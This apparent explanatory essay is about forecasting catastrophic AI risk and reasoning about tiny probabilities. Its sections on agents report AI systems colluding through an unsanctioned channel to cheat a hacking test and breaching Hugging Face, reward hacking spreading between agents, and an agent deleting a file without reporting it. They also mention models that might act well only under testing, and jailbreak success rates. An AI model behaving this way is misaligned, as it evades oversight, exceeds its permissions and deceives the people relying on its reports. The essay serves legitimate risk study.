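In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one. Separate estimates are more informative than one overall figure because readers can apply their own view of how fast AI will advance.

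The panel's overall figure of 5% by 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The gap shows how much an "expert estimate" can depend on who the organizers invite. The two groups contain different people, and the tournament recruited partly from organizations concerned with existential risk, so the lower figure does not mean that experts have become less worried.

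The last row of the table comes from four AI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic). The institute publishes the median of their forecasts on a regularly updated dashboard. Models can answer thousands of questions and quickly take in new information. In July 2026 one of them matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. The institute says this gives "some basis" for believing that AI forecasts may now be the best available.

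But that test can only score questions whose answers are known, so it has the same weakness as the superforecasters' short-range record. The four models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and with only four forecasts, replacing one model could shift the median noticeably. All four models come from two companies and were probably trained on much of the same published writing about AI risk, including earlier human forecasts. Agreement between their forecasts and human ones would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods.

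The dashboard may be more useful for its forecasts of smaller harms, which cover epidemics, cyberattacks and other incidents with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The institute cautions that illness and economic losses, not only deaths, can reach a threshold. Such events are common enough that some of the forecasts will eventually be tested. The median expert on the human panel similarly gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. A good record on events of this size would be some reason to trust the estimates for larger catastrophes, though Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate unprecedented events.

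### The dispute over P(doom)

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction. The term attracted wide attention in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a number sounds scientific but is not based on any data.

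The economist Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's way of making forecasters accountable is not much use if the event is everyone's death. Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, had forecasters define an event, set a deadline and wait. Harford adds that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, such as to get attention or build a reputation. Even an accurate number can miss what matters. A maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power without seriously considering that laptops and game consoles might supply it. Harford suggests that discussing scenarios would have served the company better.

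Karger argues for using numbers because people who debate policy already assume that a risk is, or isn't, large enough to matter, but seldom say how large they think it is. "High" might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. He describes an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and, when pressed, put the chance at about 15%. Without that figure, listeners would have badly misunderstood her optimism, but a figure given on the spot in an interview may not reflect a considered belief.

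Numbers do carry information that words lose. Replacing the figures in a set of 764,448 geopolitical forecasts with verbal categories consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Hubinger's figure is at least five times the expert panel's 2%, although it refers to a worse disaster and less than half as many years, and the phrase "serious risk" would hide that disagreement. But people can easily repeat a number without its conditions. Shendruk presents the 10% as a forecast for 2030, which shortens Hubinger's decade to about four years.

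Harford's criticism is persuasive against a bare P(doom) with no definition, deadline or reasons. It is weaker against the tournament and the panel, which supply all three. People who use scenarios instead must still judge which dangers deserve money and attention first. How much the number matters depends on the decision. Karger suspects that people who disagree tenfold about AI risk might still support many of the same policies, such as making developers liable for harm. For a costly measure such as halting development, the difference between 0.38% and 3% could decide the matter, and the tournament's results so far do not show which is closer to the truth.

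## Experiments on predicting unseen extremes

Researchers can test forecasting methods on extremes they can observe, without waiting for a global catastrophe. They can hide the largest events in a record and check whether a method predicts them from the rest. They can also give the method a small sample from a system that can produce any number of cases, then draw enough further cases to see the rare ones. Epidemics suit neither approach well, because perhaps only two on record killed more than a tenth of humanity. Weather suits the first approach because records include dozens of extreme storms, and language models suit the second because they can produce billions of outputs.

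### Hiding the strongest cyclones

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather to predict the next few hours, and they repeat that step to forecast days ahead. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether one such model, FourCastNet, could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They took a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015 and removed from one copy every moment when sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top of the scale.

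Removing the strong cyclones took out a quarter of the data, so Sun and colleagues made a control data set that was missing a random quarter but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five versions of the model on each data set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

One of these was Hurricane Lee in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from versions trained on strong cyclones reached Category 5 pressures, though about a day late. The versions trained without them predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover. Their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, which corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm. Results were similar for all 20 cyclones. Even when a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the range in that data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but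 only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The usual scores would not have revealed this failure on Category 5 storms. The versions trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on everyday global weather, on weak cyclones and on the paths of strong ones.

### When storms elsewhere help

The reduced data still contained very low pressures, because storms outside the tropics can be as deep as tropical cyclones, but these low pressures did not help. Pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm, because tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, whereas storms further from the equator draw theirs mainly from temperature contrasts.

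The model did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data. Versions trained on strong cyclones from elsewhere, but none from the western Pacific, predicted that all 13 test cyclones there would intensify. For three of them, the forecasts were about as good as those from the model trained on the full data. Smart Cities Dive (2026) quotes Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers, as saying that a model can forecast an event with no precedent in one region if it "occurred once in a while in another region". The team reached the same conclusion from the 2024 storm over Dubai, which an AI model forecast eight days ahead even though the storm brought twice the highest rainfall in the training data for that area.

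This reconciles two seemingly conflicting headlines from the University of Chicago. In 2025, UChicago News' *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* reported that neural networks cannot forecast events beyond the scope of their training data. In October 2026, the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth published *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, whose full title adds that they do so by learning from other regions. An event can be unprecedented in one region but resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data. This does not help with a global catastrophe, because no other region can supply examples.

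Newer models forecast real cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational versions outperformed a leading physics-based system, by a larger margin near cyclones than across the globe. But these models had strong cyclones in their training data, so the result does not show that they can extrapolate. Sun and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of storm. They expect other AI models to share its weakness but did not test them. They suggest adding stronger storms from physics-based simulations to the training data, though the accuracy of the forecasts would then depend on the physics in the simulation.

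### Probabilities too small to sample

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model produces some output once in a million tries, a test with 65,000 tries will probably never show it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate such probabilities. They fed three very small models random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or pieces of computer code, and asked how often each model would rate a given token most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

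The more successful approach was importance sampling, which deliberately draws the inputs most likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one input in a million triggers the output. If the researcher makes the triggering inputs 10,000 times more common, the output will appear about once in 100 runs. Each appearance then counts as only 1/10,000 of a case, so the estimate is

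0.01 × 0.0001 = 1 in a million.

The other approach used the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. Wu and Hilton split each set of numbers into two parts and recombined parts from different runs as if they were independent. In principle, 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion combinations. The method was less accurate than importance sampling, but it does not need to find any input that triggers the output. That could matter when a model has a hidden trigger that a search might never find.

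Wu and Hilton compared methods using the score p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, however small p is, so unlike the Brier score, this score remains sensitive to errors in tiny probabilities. The score is infinite when the estimate is zero, and the estimates often were. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

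Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the score with one that stays finite at zero and tried a different method, multilevel splitting, which treats a rare event as a series of more common steps. The program keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with the copies. If one state in ten gets through each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. The estimate is reliable only if the varied copies resemble states that real inputs would produce.

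On the same small models, splitting was usually more accurate than recombining when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. Recombining tended to overestimate, so it could do better when the score penalized underestimates much more heavily. Parulekar and Liu conclude that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks. That is reasonable when deciding whether to raise an alarm about a single risk, but less so when comparing several, since the method may exaggerate some more than others.

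### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A developer about to release a model also needs to know how bad the worst of many queries will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues predict this from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a particular sentence, they can calculate this probability without sampling, even when it is as low as one in 100 million, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token in the sentence.

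The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each of, say, 1,000 test queries.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, find the fraction S of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to get the score expected from the worst of n queries, and convert it back into a probability.

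The line should be straight if the scores have a thin tail (shape parameter ξ = 0 in extreme value theory). If the line is straight, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it halves each time.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | 1 in 100 million |
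| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1.15 | 1 in 3 |

A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure. But among 100,000 queries, the worst one would produce a failure one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten scores, was too low in 72%.

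The average error is less reassuring: 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Some error is unavoidable because the worst query in any batch depends partly on luck. But ten points are also very few for fitting a tail. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman suggest 50 for a power law.

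The same method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, which Jones and colleagues asked a model under 100,000 different sets of background instructions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. When that probability had not yet exceeded 50% in any test case, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 14 points, only slightly better than the bell curve's average error of 18.

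*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures elicitation probabilities for whole answers, which can be harmful in many wordings, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. The method alters a model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, samples answers from this unsafe version, and weights each one by how likely the original model was to write it. This is importance sampling applied to outputs instead of inputs. The method needed only 500 samples to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

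Angell and colleagues also put 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer, but over 10,000 tries it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if every answer were safe.

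### Unfamiliar users and determined attackers

All these forecasts assume that later queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two differ. They also extrapolated at most a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They expect the line to continue, but acknowledge that users may use models in new ways and that adversaries may adapt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They could still forecast the average and worst results for new requests from a test set, but presumably only if the new requests were similar.

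Attackers choose their queries rather than drawing them at random. In November 2026 the security company Gray Swan held a contest in which 4,508 people tried to make AI models break their rules. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 157,308 of their 5.7 million attempts succeeded, or 2.8%. For the most resistant model, the rate was only 0.3%. Even at that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, though the contest attempts were not independent draws from one pool. Only 1,179 people succeeded against any model, and they averaged 133 successes each, so the danger depends on the attackers' skill and persistence as well as on the model.

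A model might also behave well only when it detects a test. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a range of inputs broad enough that every situation the model could meet after release has at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. But a model could misbehave only when it sees a signal that almost no test input contains. The test scores might then show no upward trend to extrapolate, just as the weather model's ordinary scores did not show that it would miss a Category 5 cyclone.

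### Agents that fail together

Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure among n queries as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which treats the outputs as independent. This is a poor assumption for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and often work side by side. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR and the safety organization Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned channel to communicate, although each was running in a separate, supposedly isolated environment. Within four hours they had developed a universal cheat for the test. They then spent days working together on ways to get the scorer to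 accept it.

METR found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. If each agent had a 1% chance of joining, independent of the others, about 12 would have joined, and the chance of 700 joining would have been effectively zero. Agents built on the same model share its weaknesses, so the model is a common cause of failure. The channel also let one agent's discovery reach the rest. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity, but uncertainty about the details hardly affects the conclusion that the agents did not act independently.

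*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check instead of doing the task. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because agents influence each other this strongly, tests that run them one at a time could measure a low rate of cheating correctly and still miss the danger of hundreds failing at once.

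### Rates that tests can measure

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

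Such rates are high enough to measure directly, without extreme value theory. A company that ran the best of these agents a million times a day on similar tasks could expect it to cheat about 8,000 times a day. For the most dangerous behaviours, far lower rates matter. A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail 1,000 times a day. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take three million independent runs without a failure. If the savings that Angell and colleagues achieved carried over to agents, the test would still need at least 150,000 runs.

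Measuring a failure rate also requires detecting each failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its hacking tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much harm the worst cheat could do. Gray Swan's figures could support a forecast of how many files agents will wrongly delete, but using them to forecast a catastrophe requires assuming that large failures arise in the same way as small ones, an assumption that failed for the cyclones.

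## Tiny probabilities and the limits of expected value

Someone who knew every probability exactly would still need a rule for deciding what to do. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which treats a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a billion lives as being as bad as the certain loss of one. Many people who find this rule reasonable at ordinary odds find it absurd when the probabilities are tiny.

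### The St Petersburg game

In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a puzzle about a game of chance. In its standard form, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected winnings are

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit. Anyone who simply maximized expected winnings would pay any price to play, even though the player has a 75% chance of winning no more than $4. (The winnings have a tail exponent of 1.)

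The game takes its name from the St Petersburg journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an answer in 1738. He argued that an extra dollar benefits people less the richer they are, and measured this benefit, or utility, by the logarithm of their wealth. Doubling the prize then adds only a fixed amount of utility, while the probability halves, so the expected utility is finite. By this rule, someone with $1,000 should pay up to about $11 to play, and a millionaire up to about $21. A real bank would also run out of money. Each toss that the bank can cover adds a dollar to the expected winnings, so with a billion-dollar bank they are only about $30.

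These answers work for money, but the economist Karl Menger showed in 1934 that the paradox returns if the prizes grow fast enough to offset their diminishing utility. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore presents a modern version with prizes in units of utility. Lives saved are a natural example, because the millionth person rescued has as much to lose as the first.

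### Pascal's mugging

The same problem arises with a single finite prize. Yudkowsky named it Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, eventually to 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal thinks there is even a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, the expected gain is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

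One response to Pascal's mugging is that bigger promises deserve less belief. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a random person's claims about their own powers are poor evidence about the fate of vast numbers of people. If a promise ten times as large is less than a tenth as credible, the mugger lowers the promise's expected value by making it larger. Yudkowsky objected that a strict penalty of this kind would force people to reject even excellent evidence that someone could affect that many others.

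Some penalty seems right when strangers make wild promises. But the penalty works by lowering the probability assigned to the promise, so it does not help someone who faces a genuine tiny chance of an enormous outcome.

### Twenty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty does not depend on accepting expected value. In the paper's story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1% of its current value.

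| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 20,000 | 10^20,000 | 2 in a billion |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but anyone who accepts all 20,000 has swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. There are three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them unpalatable:

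- **Recklessness** means accepting every trade. More generally, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Other philosophers call this view fanaticism.
- **Timidity** means refusing some trade no matter how large the new prize is, even though the chance of winning falls only slightly.
- **Giving up transitivity** means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket can then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

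Few philosophers give up transitivity. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the previous one, but prefers the first to the last, would pay a small fee for every swap and could end up with the first ticket again and less money. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, although they concede that the problems with the other two are a reason to take it more seriously.

Timidity is easier to accept for one's own life than for other people's. A person might decide that a million years of life is enough. *Summary*, Francis's short guide to the paradox, replaces years of life with lives saved, and it is hard to name a number of strangers beyond which saving more would hardly matter. The paradox also applies to disasters. Someone reckless about disasters would accept any certain harm to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one. Someone timid would at some point let a disaster become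 vastly larger to make it very slightly less likely.

### The case for fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) begins with a choice between two donations of $2,000. One buys bed nets and is certain to prevent a death from malaria. The other pays for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this conclusion is absurd but argues that every way of avoiding it is worse.

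He first questions the intuition against fanaticism. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people treat 1% as zero, their intuitions about one-in-a-billion chances are weak evidence. This removes one reason to reject fanaticism without giving a reason to accept it.

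The usual defence of expected value is that following it works out well over many bets. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once. Wilkinson answers that countless people make moral decisions, so their gambles can average out even if one person's cannot. This is persuasive at moderately long odds, since a million independent projects with a one-in-a-million chance each would have a 63% chance of at least one success. It is much less persuasive at 1 in 10^100. If everyone alive made such a gamble every second for a billion years, the chance of even one success would still be less than 1 in 10^73. Wilkinson adds that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but that seems a weak basis for a policy on Earth.

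Beckstead and Thomas offer a stronger argument, that timid choices depend on events the chooser cannot affect. Suppose a timid agency prefers a 50.1% chance of saving a million lives to a 50% chance of saving a trillion and a million. It must choose between two projects, A and B, while strangers in a distant galaxy run their own rescue.

| | 50% chance | 0.1% chance | 49.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
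| Lives saved in the distant galaxy either way | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Extra lives saved by project A | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| Extra lives saved by project B | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |

Project B is obviously better, because it has a 50% chance of saving a trillion lives, whereas A has a 0.1% chance of saving a million. But once the agency adds in the distant rescue, the totals match the ones it has already ranked, so it must choose A. If there had been no distant rescue, it would have chosen B. These numbers are invented, but every timid view about saving lives leads to some case like this, unless it gives less weight to distant lives.

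Wilkinson's final argument concerns uncertainty about the past. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism, does not rank a particular long shot above a safe option, and doesn't know how much happiness and suffering there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If that uncertainty is wide enough, adding the unknown past value to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. That seems to make the long shot better. Yet if archaeologists settled the facts, the person would stop ranking the long shot higher, whatever the findings were. The person knows this in advance but still has to rank it higher until the research is done. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

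### Russell's reply

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) uses the principles behind both arguments to challenge them. The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that distant events our choices don't affect should not change how we rank our options. Russell shows that separability leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives matters.

Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, and let X and Y be games with the same odds that create one fewer life (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is better than both X and Y. By separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there. But Russell ties the games together with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, their results are swapped. X and Y each keep their original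 odds. The table shows what happens on heads.

| Result of W | X | Y | X and Y together | W in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

The two totals are always equal, so W in both places cannot be better. Anyone who counts only lives must therefore give up separability in general, whether or not they are a fanatic.

The Indus Valley argument relies on a similar principle, that one option cannot be better than another if it would no longer be better whatever one went on to learn. Fanatics break this rule too. Suppose they can play one of two independent St Petersburg games, the second slightly more generous than the first. The second is better, but they know that once they learn its prize, which is always finite, they will wish they could play the first instead.

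Weaker versions of both principles, limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes, avoid these contradictions and still support fanaticism. Russell doubts there is a good reason to accept the weaker versions while rejecting the general ones, but he does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. His reply considerably weakens the Indus Valley argument. The galaxy example is harder to dismiss because it involves only a few outcomes and finite numbers, and choosing A still looks like a mistake.

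Fanaticism also has the troubling consequence that any chance of an infinite good, however small, beats any finite good. If some finite prize makes a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite prize must do so too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that could build a utopia but instead spends nearly all its resources searching for infinite value. The search is hopeless, but the society never stops, because it can never be certain that the search will fail.

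### A ceiling on utility

The simplest way to be timid is to put a ceiling on utility, as the economist Kenneth Arrow recommended in 1970 to avoid the St Petersburg paradox. Suppose the utility of x years of happy life is

u(x) = x / (x + 1,000),

which gets ever closer to 1 but never reaches it. Someone with this utility function accepts the devil's first six trades and refuses the seventh. They then have a 99.4% chance of living a million years. A million years is already within 0.1% of the ceiling, so no prize is worth giving up another 0.1% of that chance. This seems a sensible place to stop.

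The same kind of formula gives disturbing results when applied to deaths. If the harm from D billion deaths is D/(D + 1), the death of all 8.3 billion people has a harm of 0.89, and a 50% chance of it has an expected harm of 0.45. The certain death of 820 million people has a slightly greater harm than that. An official who used this formula would therefore accept a 50% chance of human extinction to avoid the certain death of 820 million people, although the gamble has five times as many expected deaths. Beckstead and Thomas find such extreme risk-seeking about disasters especially implausible.

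A much higher ceiling would avoid this result, because harm would then rise almost in proportion to deaths up to the whole world population. But it would also mean that tiny chances of enormous benefits could again outrank certain, smaller ones. If the ceiling is worth 10^20 individual lives, any chance above 1 in 10^20 of getting close enough to it is better than saving one life for certain.

A ceiling on value can even make expected value favor long shots it would otherwise reject. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that past generations lived equally well. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would benefit a few people, and only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. If the historians are right, the world is already so close to the ceiling that benefiting everyone adds almost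 nothing, so the second policy can have the higher expected value.

People may also be unsure whether utility has a ceiling. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a theory with a ceiling and 1% confident in one without, and adds the two theories' utilities, weighted by confidence. The sum has no ceiling, so this person must behave recklessly even though they are nearly certain that recklessness is wrong. Beckstead and Thomas note that one could equally take this as an objection to combining moral theories in that way.

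### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying in the next 24 hours, which was 1 in 10,189 according to mortality tables. Monton has revived the approach, which philosophers now call probability discounting.

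Buffon's threshold is flawed because whether a risk falls below it depends on how one divides the risk. In his own example, the daily chance of death is 1 in 10,189, and a man who ignores that chance every day for a year has ignored a 3.5% chance of dying that year.

Suppose an agency ignores any risk with a probability below one in a million, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that some laboratory will start a deadly pandemic this year. If 100 laboratories contribute equally to that risk, each has a 1 in 10 million chance of starting one. The agency will ignore all of them if it assesses each laboratory separately, but will act if it assesses them together. Assessing the risk by day instead of by year has the same effect, since 1 in 100,000 a year is about 1 in 36.5 million a day.

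An analyst can also divide outcomes too finely. A shuffled pack of cards can end up in about 8 × 10^67 orders, each with a probability far below any sensible threshold, so someone who ignored every improbable outcome would have to ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by treating a death toll as negligible only if the chance of a toll at least that high is below the threshold. If an escape from any of the 100 laboratories would kill a billion people, the chance of a billion deaths is 1 in 100,000, and the agency cannot ignore it by listing the laboratories separately.

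That repair leaves open which period or group of decisions to assess together. For a public policy, the natural choice is everything the policy covers for as long as it lasts. But few catastrophic risks would then be small enough to ignore. Even extinction from natural causes, which forecasters put at about 1 in 2 million a year, has a probability of about 1 in 20,000 over a century.

Any threshold also creates an abrupt cutoff. A chance of saving 10^80 lives that falls just below it counts for no more than a chance of saving one life that falls just above it. Fanaticism returns just above the threshold, because a large enough prize can still outweigh any sure good.

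The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a flexible threshold for ignoring small probabilities, one that can vary from one decision to the next, arguing that nobody can be expected to calculate with infinite precision. Wilkinson objects that if people may be imprecise about zero, they may be equally imprecise about the threshold. Probabilities just above it would then be negligible too, and repeating the step would eventually make every probability negligible. Smith's argument also shows at most that people may ignore tiny chances, not that they must, so someone could follow his rule and still pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game.

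A reported probability may also fall below the threshold only because it leaves out the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Discounting tiny probabilities may also matter less in practice than its supporters hope. According to a summary of her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen accepts that discounting protects people from Pascal's mugging but argues that it does not undermine the case for prioritizing the far future.

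### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

The philosopher Christian Tarsney keeps only one principle for choosing between gambles, stochastic dominance, which hardly anyone disputes. Option A stochastically dominates option B if A is at least as likely as B to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Tarsney thinks people should choose the dominant option when there is one, and that otherwise neither option is better. The rule can even compare some gambles with infinite expected value. For example, a St Petersburg game that always pays an extra dollar dominates the ordinary one.

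Considered in isolation, neither saving one life for certain nor a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000 dominates the other. The sure option is more likely to save at least one life, and the gamble is more likely to save at least two. But nobody knows how much good and bad the rest of the world contains, and adding this background uncertainty to both options can make one dominate the other.

To see why, pick any target for the total value of the world. The sure life makes the difference only if the background falls short of the target by no more than one life. The gamble makes the difference if the background falls short by up to 10,000 lives and the gamble pays off. If all those shortfalls are about equally likely, the gamble succeeds

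10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10

times as often. This is also the ratio of the expected values.

The calculation works only if the background uncertainty is wide. The table uses an invented background in which probabilities fall exponentially on both sides of the middle. It compares two gambles against saving one life for certain.

| Typical deviation of the background | Does a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000 lives dominate? | Does a 1 in a billion chance of saving a trillion lives dominate? |
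|---|---|---|
| 100 lives | No | No |
| 1 million lives | Yes | No |
| 10 billion lives | Yes | Yes |

In this example, a gamble cannot dominate, however large the prize, if its probability of winning is below about one divided by the typical deviation. A person with a background deviation of 10 billion lives must therefore accept some one-in-a-billion gambles but can refuse a chance of 1 in 10^100. Unlike Buffon's threshold, which has to be chosen separately, this limit comes from the person's own uncertainty.

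But the rule offers no guidance on the most disputed gambles. Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because accepting an extreme long shot is no worse than refusing it. A government could spend its whole budget on such a gamble or ignore it, and neither choice would be a mistake. The rule's ranking of gambles also depends on how uncertain people are about distant places. Better telescopes could narrow that uncertainty and so remove the reason to take a gamble on Earth, which is the same feature Wilkinson found absurd.

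### Risk-weighted utility

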